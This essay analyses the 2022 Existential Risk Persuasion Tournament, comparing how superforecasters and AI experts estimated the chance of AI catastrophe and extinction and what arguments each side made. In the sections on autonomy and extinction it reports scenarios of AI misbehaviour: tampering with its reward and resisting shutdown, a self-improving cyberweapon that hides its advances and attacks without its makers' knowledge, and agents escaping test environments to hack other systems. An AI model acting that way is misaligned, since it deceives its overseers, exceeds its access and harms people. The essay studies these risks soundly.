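# Why superforecasters doubted that AI would cause human extinction: the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

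## The tournament and its estimates of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that develops and tests forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Participants estimated how likely nuclear war, disease, artificial intelligence (AI) and other causes were to kill a large part of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They then debated their answers for months. About half of them were superforecasters, generalists who had accurately predicted events a year or two ahead in earlier tournaments, mostly in geopolitics and economics. The rest were experts on the risks themselves. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

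Before the XPT, most people who wanted a number for such risks used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that these were one person's estimates. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research had identified the superforecasters, could not find a systematic survey of a large group, and in 2021 they applied for money to run one.

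### Four stages

In the first stage, each participant gave private forecasts, with reasons, before seeing anyone else's. The organisers then formed separate online teams of superforecasters and experts. An expert team could mix fields, so an AI researcher might work with a specialist in nuclear weapons. Team members compared arguments and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone debated and revised again. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members could make a final change.

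Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe. They also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money the largest AI training run would cost by 2024. Each team wrote a rationale summarizing its members' arguments for high and low forecasts. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped them most, and FRI paid the winners, so participants could earn money for being persuasive as well as for being accurate. They wrote more than five million words. The gap on AI narrowed somewhat between the first and last stages but stayed wide.

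The result is unusual enough that other researchers rely on it. Matt Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), treated the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, but warned that this did not make them correct.

### The questions and the medians

Karger's team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. In the XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people at the 2022 population. Extinction meant that humanity died out or fell below 5,000 people. Because both definitions are based on deaths, they exclude a future in which AI systems ran the world and billions of people lived on without any say in it, although many people who worry about AI would call that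 a disaster.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives the following medians. The numbers in brackets are the people who answered.

| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
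| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

The size of the gap between the groups depends on how it is measured. The experts' probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, but only about eight times by 2100. In percentage points, the gap grows from almost nothing in 2030 to 2.6 points in 2100. Karger thinks both measures are useful. The ratio matters to someone who decides how much to spend on prevention by multiplying the probability of a disaster by the damage it would do, because the experts' 2100 estimate gives an answer about eight times larger than the superforecasters'. Someone who wants to keep the risk below a fixed ceiling, say 5%, needs the absolute level. By that standard, the disagreement about catastrophe matters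 more than the one about extinction, since the experts' 12% is over the ceiling and the superforecasters' 2.13% is under it.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, and they gave no other single cause a higher chance of doing so. Their estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI was still well below the experts' 3%.

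A separate question covered all causes together. There the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 9% chance of catastrophe, while the median expert gave 6% and 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). It is easy to mistake these for the AI figures. Karger did so in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, offering "6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters" as the result on AI after having correctly given 3% and 0.38% earlier in the same conversation. (It doesn't help that the AI experts' median on AI extinction in the private first stage was also 6%.)

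### Who took part

FRI's working paper lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post swaps the two totals, but its own table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, which would be impossible if there had been only 80 of them. Of the 80 experts, 12 worked on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. The other 32 worked on AI, so the 3% comes from about thirty people.

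FRI wrote to university departments, companies and think tanks, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The pay was between $2,000 and $10,000. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. The experts they chose ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students.

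Karger calls this a convenience sample, and it is hard to say whom it represents. Katja Grace's surveys at AI Impacts, a research group, draw from a known population, a list of computer science authors, but the XPT had no such list. Self-selection may also have skewed the forecasts in both directions. The most alarmed experts may have stayed out because they thought they had more useful things to do about the risks than spend months forecasting them, which would make the expert median too low. Three superforecasters told Karger that they were staying out because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers. If many others stayed out for the same reason without saying so, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general, and 0.38% is too high for the wider group.

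Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and many of its members rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. About 42% of the experts had been to one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If those experts were already worried when they joined the tournament, a different pool of experts would probably have produced a lower median. With only 29 answers, the median is the fifteenth in order of size, so replacing four or five worried people with unworried ones could move it noticeably. But attendance alone is poor evidence of bias, because a person who studies the risks of AI and finds the arguments convincing is quite likely to end up at such a meetup, and in that case the worry came first. The 42% also covers all 80 experts, and the share among the 32 who worked on AI may have been different.

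Experts also dropped out far more often than superforecasters during the tournament, at 51% compared with 19%. If FRI had counted only those who stayed, the expert median could have moved without anyone changing their mind, because worried people left sooner than calm ones or the reverse. Karger considers the dropout a big problem for measuring how much the debate changed people's views, but a small one for the final medians, since those who stayed hardly moved. The counts in the table support the second point. About 17 of the 89 superforecasters dropped out, yet the AI medians include 88, so FRI must have kept the last answers of people who left. The medians therefore don't reflect only the most persistent participants, but some of the forecasts, probably a larger share on the expert side, come from people who may never have argued with the other group.

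### Paying for answers nobody can check

On the short-run questions, FRI could pay for accuracy in the usual way. It set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which people do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. The usual example is the Brier score, which penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and states *p* expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*², which is smallest when *p* is 0.3.

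Rewarding forecasters once the outcome is known doesn't work for questions about 2100, because few participants will be alive to collect, and nobody will be if humanity goes extinct. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say instead. In the XPT, each participant gave three numbers on a long-run question: their own belief, a prediction of the superforecasters' answer and a prediction of the experts' answer. Only the two predictions counted towards the reward.

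Suppose that one participant believes there is a 2% chance of AI extinction, and guesses that the superforecasters' median will be 0.5% and the experts' 4%. The true medians are 0.38% and 3%, so the guesses miss by 0.12 and 1 percentage points. A second participant also believes 2%, assumes that everybody agrees, and guesses 2% for both groups, missing by 1.62 and 1 points. The first participant gets the better score, because only the guesses about other people are scored. The medians in the table are medians of personal beliefs, so no money depended on them directly. Hadshar describes the XPT's long-run forecasts as incentivised, which is true of the predictions about other people but only loosely true of the 0.38% and 3%.

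Karger and colleagues use a hypothetical example to explain why guessing other people's guesses might lead forecasters towards the truth. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Any matching answer is stable, since whoever departs from it loses the prize. But if Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, they can count on a match only at 500 million, so they have to do the modelling too.

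They also give the incentive as a formula. Let *T* be a forecaster's best estimate of the truth and *O* the forecaster's guess at the average answer of the others. If the forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, the best single answer to submit is

(α*T* + π*O*) / (α + π).

The prize rewards honesty when the forecaster expects the others to be looking honestly at the same world, because *T* and *O* are then the same. If the forecaster thinks the others are biased, *T* and *O* differ, and the prize rewards moving the answer away from the truth. The XPT avoided that distortion by asking for the two separately. But the argument rests on the assumption that people who work hard at a question expect others who work hard to reach the same answer, and the XPT could not ensure that. On AI extinction, two groups worked for months and their final estimates still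 differed by a factor of eight.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 by asking 1,284 members of the public ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They promised one group prizes for accuracy under the Brier score, a second group prizes for coming close to a panel of superforecasters, and a third group prizes drawn at random. The first two groups did about equally well, with median errors of −0.53 and −0.52 on a standardised scale where lower is better, compared with −0.34 for the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the Brier score. These forecasts looked less than four weeks ahead, so they provide little evidence about how well the method works over 78 years.

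In the XPT, superforecasters scored better than experts, and in both groups higher scorers gave lower risk estimates. Hadshar reports the top fifth of each group separately. The 16 best-scoring superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100. The five best-scoring AI experts had a median of 0.24%, lower than the median for all superforecasters. For AI catastrophe, the medians were 1.82% and 3%, respectively.

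Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. The superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their lead therefore doesn't show that the less worried group had better judgment about AI.

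The pattern within each group may have an equally mundane cause. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. People with high estimates will make that mistake if they assume that others think roughly as they do. If one participant believes 15% and guesses 5% for the superforecasters, and another believes 0.2% and guesses 0.4%, the first loses points and the second gains them, whichever is right about AI. Misjudging other participants' views is still an error, and the paper treats it as a sign that people were seeking confirmation of what they already thought, so the scores probably deserve a little weight.

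The superforecasters' estimates deserve less weight after 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could check some forecasts against events. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covered 38 short-run questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. It found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall in the first three years, although the superforecasters had done better at reciprocal scoring. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

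## Whether the danger lies in people misusing AI or in AI acting on its own

Forecasters can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right about how many people it will kill, because even a capable system needs some way to do harm. The harm might come from misuse, in which people cause it with AI on purpose or recklessly, or from misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Someone who takes misuse seriously but doubts misalignment will probably give AI a modest chance of causing a catastrophe and a much smaller chance of ending humanity. At first sight, the superforecasters' estimates of 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction seem to fit this view.

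The best evidence of what participants thought is in the team rationales, which Hadshar's post summarizes and quotes at length. The post sorts the arguments by whether they favoured a lower or higher forecast, not by who made them, so it is only indirect evidence of what superforecasters and experts argued.

### Harm through human hands

AI can make existing dangers worse without having any aims of its own. One participant worried that armed forces tend to adopt new technology, overrate their own abilities and misunderstand what they have adopted. This participant thought that using AI in strategic planning would make nuclear war more likely, and that the chance was growing over time. Another team argued that militaries want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, so they may give AI a larger part in the decision, believing it less likely than a person to launch by mistake. The team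 thought AI might be more likely to do so.

None of this requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the work people do. One rationale listed areas where much narrower systems could do great damage: war, nuclear material, pathogens, the energy supply, the internet, food and finance. After seeing supply chains break down during the COVID-19 pandemic, one team thought control over logistics would be enough to inflict major harm.

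Low forecasters responded to these worries by arguing that AI's risk should be measured by how many more people die with it than would have died without it, and that AI may help defenders as much as attackers. One team argued that AI might make a nuclear first strike harder, or leave deterrence about as strong as it is now. Swarms of small armed drones could kill every civilian in an area, but thermobaric bombs, which ignite a cloud of fuel, can already do that. AI could help someone design a deadly pathogen, but it could also help others find a vaccine, though producing it at scale would take time. Another team doubted that anyone, however intelligent, could design, build and release a biological weapon that killed 10% of humanity, because this would take a lot of laboratory work and probably some cooperation from the people under attack.

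Forecasters who thought the extinction risk was low saw misuse of AI as a real but limited danger. They could picture it easily because it relies on existing institutions and weapons.

### What an AI acting on its own would need

For an AI system to kill people on a large scale without anyone wanting it to, more has to go wrong than in a case of deliberate misuse. The system needs some reason to act against people and control over something dangerous, and the safeguards have to fail. A forecaster who thinks each of these is possible but unlikely will give the whole scenario a low probability, because the individual probabilities multiply.

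The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had made an estimate of this kind, which Hadshar lists beside the XPT's. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people could build, at an affordable price, AI systems that plan ahead and understand their strategic position. If so, there was an 80% chance of strong incentives to deploy them. Carlsmith then gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than versions that look attractive but seek power in unintended ways, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems would go on to seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage:

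0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

Someone who accepts the first two figures and puts 10% on each of the others gets about 0.5% without treating any step as impossible. A trillion dollars of damage is also far less severe than 800 million deaths.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and much of the high forecasters' case is that the steps are connected. If a system has a reason to avoid being switched off, it also has a reason to gain control and to get around safeguards. The later steps are then much more likely once the first has happened, and a forecaster who treats them as independent will give an estimate that is far too low. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the system would have such a motive.

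Low forecasters asked where it would come from. One team saw no reason to expect ill intent in AI systems generally, and thought that any which did involve themselves in human affairs would want to control people, who could be useful to them, and not to destroy them. The same team asked why an AI in search of resources would confine itself to Earth when there is far more in space. (The XPT counted only deaths, so the first of these arguments supports a low forecast without being very comforting.)

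An AI expert on one of the teams replied with a scenario that requires no ill intent. Developers train many AI systems with a reward, a number that goes up when the system does what they want. A sufficiently capable system might find it easier to tamper with the number than to do the work. People who noticed would want to reprogram the system or shut it down. If the system could foresee this, it would have to stop them to protect its reward, and the expert thought this would probably be catastrophic. Other participants argued that people might die as a side effect of an AI's actions, for example if it lowered the oxygen in the atmosphere to keep metal from corroding.

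The shutdown argument is serious, but it relies on a weak assumption that training with a reward produces a system that wants the reward itself. Training might instead produce a system with habits that happened to earn reward, and such a system would have no particular interest in the reward. The argument regains some force if the system has almost any long-term goal, since being switched off would usually interfere with that goal too.

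The low forecasters were confident that people would keep control over dangerous systems. One wrote that "a human will always be kept in the loop". Another argued that no sensible government would hand nuclear weapons over to an AI, because nuclear warfare has delays built into it, so the AI's speed would bring no benefit, while the chance of it misreading a sensor would add a substantial risk. The high forecasters answered that people will hand over control because it is efficient and convenient, in armed forces as well as in daily life. Both sides agreed that handing over nuclear weapons would be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether governments would be careful enough to avoid it. The high forecasters also argued that even if governments were careful, a system good enough at hacking or at manipulating people could take control that nobody had given it.

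The low forecasters trusted safeguards partly because they expected regulation to develop if AI became dangerous. They also noted how much attention AI safety was getting, and one team thought that people tend to underestimate defence when they have no past cases to go by. Some expected developers to limit each AI system to a single function, build in fail-safes, or use some AI systems to check others.

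The high forecasters replied that safety research was falling behind. One participant cited a forecasting tournament on Hypermind in which forecasters had underestimated progress on most measures of AI ability but overestimated it on the only measure related to safety. The participant admitted that this was a single data point. The high forecasters also doubted that profit-seeking companies would be cautious, and one team observed that a single careless developer might be enough to cause disaster. Another team objected to using AI systems to check one another, fearing that rival systems would fight over the future and wipe people out in the process.

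I think the high forecasters' best argument was that people may not get a second chance to control a dangerous AI. Regulating in response to danger can work when early accidents are small enough to learn from. But if ability jumps suddenly, say because a company makes a model four times larger and unexpectedly gets AGI, the first serious failure may involve a system that people can no longer control. In trusting safeguards, the low forecasters were therefore also assuming that progress would be gradual.

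### A cyberweapon that slips its makers' control

One team's rationale includes a story that is neither purely misuse nor purely AI acting on its own. A military programme with lax safety rules builds a cyberweapon called "Stuxnet II", after the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The weapon learns to improve itself and to hide its advances. Its makers train it to take over industrial control systems and start a nuclear war against a hostile government, and it passes their test. It then launches a real attack without their knowledge on May 1, using the day's military parades as cover.

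This is misuse, because people built a weapon of mass destruction and were reckless about it. It is also AI acting on its own, because nobody ordered the attack. Even without a strange new goal, the weapon does what its makers trained it to do at a time when they don't want it done. A forecaster who had to assign these deaths to either misuse or misalignment would have to choose arbitrarily. The same is true of many of the military scenarios, in which people recklessly hand over control and a system then does something they never intended.

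### Whether superforecasters placed the risk "mainly in misuse"

A common summary of the XPT, which may come from press coverage, is that superforecasters saw AI risk mainly in misuse. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, a short account of an article in The Economist, reports that superforecasters recognized AI as a possible "force multiplier" for other risks but were less certain about the risks specific to AI. This describes what they found easier to believe, but doesn't give the share of the risk they attributed to misuse.

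The main forecasts don't directly show how much of the risk participants attributed to misuse and how much to AI acting on its own. The XPT asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction by a given date, and each participant gave one number covering all routes. Hadshar's account of the results has no separate figures for misuse and misalignment. Participants could also interpret "cause" differently. If terrorists use AI to design a pathogen, one forecaster may count the deaths under AI and another under engineered pathogens. Some teams clearly discussed human use of AI under the AI questions, but there is no way to tell how many people counted it in their forecasts.

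We also can't tell which arguments came from superforecasters, because Hadshar identifies quotations only by team number and the merged teams contained both superforecasters and experts. The rationale with the cyberweapon story refers to "the team's AI expert", so that team was evidently mixed. The arguments were also filtered. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger explained that analysts and research assistants read millions of words and picked out what they took to be the main patterns. In Karger's summary, the debate about AI catastrophe and extinction often centred on alignment, the pace of progress and whether people would choose to deploy advanced systems. The less worried side was more optimistic about alignment and more confident that people would not use risky systems, which is also a reason to expect less misuse.

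Hadshar's sorting also fits the label badly, because the scenarios about militaries, nuclear weapons and pathogens are among the arguments for *higher* forecasts. Low forecasters may have agreed with these arguments, but in the rationales they mostly explain why such things were unlikely.

The forecasts allow an indirect test. Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, which people wield, were far more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill nearly everyone. If AI risk consisted mainly of people using AI to make such weapons worse, the AI forecasts should show a roughly similar gap between the two probabilities.

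| Cause, by 2100 (superforecasters' medians) | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe ÷ extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |

If the superforecasters' entire 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe came from misuse, and such catastrophes led to extinction as rarely as in their nuclear forecasts, the chance of extinction from AI would be about 0.04%. Their actual forecast was nearly ten times that. On these assumptions, about nine-tenths of it came from something other than misuse, and AI acting on its own is the obvious candidate.

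I wouldn't rely on the exact figure. Dividing one median by another is a crude method, people are bad at estimating tiny probabilities, and AI could make human weapons deadlier than any that exist. FRI also asked about pathogens separately, in a survey after the tournament, because its funders worried that the main debate might spread dangerous ideas. But the difference is large, and it counts against the label "mainly misuse." That label is probably false for extinction. It could be true for catastrophe, though nothing in the published forecasts confirms it.

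A later Forecasting Research Institute study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, points to a mixture of the two. In it, 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in discussion with 11 people who were worried. The sceptics' highest-ranked cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, concerned the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The first can involve misuse, and the second concerns AI acting on its own. This study doesn't split the risk between them either, since one of its main questions, according to Karger, covered harm "through misuse or misalignment".

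Some AI experts, like superforecasters, also worry about how people use AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and asked them for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that the most pressing danger was unethical corporations, not "evil AI". Another named slow damage to society, such as growing inequality and autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation. These are selected answers, so they don't show how common such views are among experts.

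### The evidence by the end of 2026

On misuse, the low forecasters' point about laboratory work has held up fairly well, at least for beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. But a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with AI, or what a novice could do with a newer model.

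Newer models look more dangerous. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the developer Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, the one for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump.

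These thresholds concern help with weapons, but the number of deaths also depends on whether an attacker can produce and release the agent, and whether the epidemic spreads faster than the response can contain it. In another FRI study, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain milestones. At a constant 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic between 2026 and 2100 would be about two in three. An XPT catastrophe, however, would have to kill some 8,000 times as many people as the study's minimum. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders could bring the risk almost back to its original level.

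The low forecasters' expectations about autonomy have done worse. In December 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. In 2022 some participants had counted on fail-safes, and others on people never giving AI control over anything dangerous. These agents got past a barrier and into systems that nobody had given them access to. Regulators did respond, as the low forecasters had predicted. The same Reuters report said the European Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies. But regulators responded only after the agents had escaped, which is tolerable as long as escapes do limited damage.

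An agent can break into a computer simply because that helps it finish a task, so the disclosures are not evidence of a wish to harm people. They are even weaker evidence that an AI could kill on a large scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not make humanity lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The escapes are relevant to some of those abilities, and models have kept improving since the report.

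The sceptics in FRI's later study estimated the chance that an independent group such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Karger said they put it at about 1%. The disclosed escapes don't meet that description, but they make 1% look too low. The sceptics expected that such a finding would lead them to raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the worried group's estimate.

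## Whether an AI catastrophe could kill nearly everyone

The XPT set the threshold for extinction at 5,000 survivors, so an AI system that escaped human control and began killing people would have to kill almost everyone to cause it. About 8 billion people were alive in 2022, which means no more than one in 1.6 million could survive. A plague that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave 8 million people, 1,600 times the threshold. One team thought the difficulty of killing nearly everyone was perhaps the most common argument against extinction, and it also appears in several other rationales that Hadshar quotes.

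### The people an AI would have no reason to kill

People live almost everywhere. By one team's count, two million live in the Sahara, and about ten thousand belong to peoples who have no contact with the outside world and need nothing from it. Nuclear weapons and pathogens kill most easily in cities. Survivors would be in smaller, more isolated groups, so killing each additional person would take more effort. Even if everyone outside the Sahara died, an AI would have to kill 99.75% of the people in it to reduce the human population to 5,000.

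It is hard to see why an AI would hunt down people in remote places. Searching every small island and jungle village would gain it few resources, and the people there couldn't switch it off. One team compared them to raccoons, which humans have never tried to exterminate because raccoons pose little threat. The team thought that easily more than 5,000 people live in places where an AI would have to hunt them down. Another team concluded that an AI would have to be "explicitly focused on causing human extinction".

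People would also fight back. An AI would need computer chips, mines and robot factories to kill on this scale, and one team expected armed forces to attack these while the AI was still trying to get control of them. The team pointed to American forces underwater and in space, and to the militaries of Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan. Some sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's later study argued that an AI would need both intelligence and strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. If they are right, an AI that killed everyone too early would lose the workers who ran its power stations.

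One team took the argument too far by claiming that a single uncontacted tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. That might be true, but the XPT counted any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, and such a tribe would have only a few hundred people. Even the ten thousand uncontacted people are only twice the threshold, so the two million people in the Sahara are much better evidence.

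High forecasters replied that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet. Better technology might make it easier to kill people in remote places, but it wouldn't give an AI a reason to. It answers the argument only if it spreads by itself, so that killing everyone takes little more effort than killing most people. One team suggested self-replicating nanobots whose emissions would cause a mass extinction, although it acknowledged that Eric Drexler, who had described such a "grey goo", had since walked back his concerns. Another team doubted that an AI could design proteins that do much more than existing ones, or could make and release enough of them to kill even 10% of humanity. Nobody can rule out an unimagined technology, so how much weight forecasters should give the possibility depends on how far beyond human ability they expect AI to get by 2100.

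An AI might also kill people because they threatened it. That would explain an attack on governments, armies and AI companies better than a search of the Sahara for survivors. The survivors' descendants might rebuild an industrial society and become dangerous, but an AI that had defeated every army could probably just keep watch on them. However, a search that looks impractical to a person might take such an AI almost no effort, and then even a slight threat could be reason enough to search.

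The best answer to the argument that people in remote places would survive is that they could die as a side effect of the AI's other actions. Besides the AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere, teams imagined one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold, and one that turns all the matter on Earth into computing hardware. Such changes could kill people in the jungle without the AI having to find them or care whether they live. Humans have also driven species extinct without having to intend it, which is a worse precedent than the raccoon. The worried participants in the later study pointed out that the arrival of humans has often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents.

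But oxygen makes up about a fifth of the air, and removing enough of it to kill people would take industry on a planetary scale. Governments would probably notice long before people died. An AI could continue only if it had already overcome the armies that the low forecasters were counting on, or had become too powerful for them to stop. Side effects therefore explain how people in remote villages could die, but not how an AI would overcome military resistance. They may also take decades, possibly too long for a forecast that ends in 2100.

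### Where the eightfold gap comes from

The difficulty of killing everyone explains surprisingly little of the disagreement about 2100. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. For superforecasters this is 0.38 / 2.13, or about 18%, and for the AI experts it is 3 / 12, or 25%. The gap between the two extinction forecasts can then be split into two factors:

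3 / 0.38 ≈ (12 / 2.13) × (25 / 17.8)

7.9 ≈ 5.6 × 1.4

Most of the disagreement about extinction by 2100 was about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The experts' probability of a catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters', while their probability that a catastrophe would become an extinction was 1.4 times as high. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' 12% chance of catastrophe and kept their own 18% chance that it would become an extinction, their extinction forecast would have risen from 0.38% to 2.1%. If they had instead kept their own chance of catastrophe and adopted the experts' 25% chance that it would become an extinction, their forecast would have risen only to 0.53%.

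The same calculation gives a different picture for earlier dates.

| By | Extinction as a share of catastrophe, superforecasters | The same share, AI experts | Gap over catastrophe | Gap over the step to extinction | Gap over extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 6% | 35 times | 5.7 times | 200 times |
| 2050 | 4% | 22% | 6.8 times | 5.4 times | 37 times |
| 2100 | 18% | 25% | 5.6 times | 1.4 times | 7.9 times |

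For 2050, the two groups disagreed almost as much about whether an AI catastrophe would kill everyone as about whether one would happen. The share of catastrophe risk that the experts assigned to extinction was already close to its level for 2100, while the superforecasters' share was still very low. One plausible reading is that both groups expected AI to become capable of killing nearly everyone, but the superforecasters expected this to happen decades later than the experts did.

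Some of the rise has nothing to do with AI. The superforecasters' share for nuclear weapons also rose, from 0.2% in 2030 to just under 2% in 2100, perhaps because a longer period gives survivors of a disaster more time to die out. But that rise was less than two percentage points, compared with about 17 for AI.

These shares come from group medians rather than any one person's forecasts, and the person in the middle on one question may be far from the middle on the other. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 0.02% and 0.4%, respectively. The medians are 2% and 0.4%, which suggests that a fifth of catastrophes end in extinction. But the three people's own shares are 50%, 1% and 4%, with a median of only 4%. With so few experts, the factor of 1.4 could easily be noise, though the factor of 5.6 is less likely to be.

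The dates also make the shares understate the chance that a catastrophe would eventually kill everyone. Extinction might take much longer than five years, and a catastrophe in 2095 that led to extinction in 2110 would count only towards the catastrophe forecast. But even a slow extinction by 2100 would almost certainly involve a catastrophe, because the population would have to shrink by an average of 60% every five years to fall from 8 billion in 2022 to 5,000 in 2100.

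The difficulty of killing everyone plays a larger role in the Forecasting Research Institute's later study, which lists disagreement about whether this would remain difficult for an advanced AI among the main reasons the sceptics and the worried participants differed. By the end of the study, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered, was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. The sceptics put the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100 at 1%, and the worried group put it at 32%. Dividing the first probability by the second, as before, gives 12% for the sceptics and about 63% for the worried group, a fivefold difference. (If the sceptics' 1% includes deaths from causes other than AI, their share for AI alone is higher and the difference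 smaller.) The groups differed much more, by a factor of 32, over whether most people would die.

### Survivors without control

Humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if people in remote villages survived. An AI might run every government and factory but leave the villagers alone because, as the forecasters with low estimates argued, they pose no threat and killing them would waste effort. Someone can therefore accept the argument about survivors and still think such a takeover is likely.

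The XPT counted only deaths, so an AI takeover in a war that killed two billion people would be a catastrophe but not an extinction, and a gradual takeover that killed nobody would be neither. The superforecasters' probability of losing control to AI could therefore be higher than both their 0.38% for extinction and their 2.13% for catastrophe. It could also be lower than 2.13%, because people might kill hundreds of millions with AI and remain in charge.

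The different definitions also make the XPT's extinction figures hard to compare with Ord's one in ten. As Hadshar points out, Ord's estimate covers any destruction of "humanity's long-term potential", which could include a permanent takeover with survivors, and it runs to 2120. These differences in scope and end date explain some of the gap between 10% and 0.38%.

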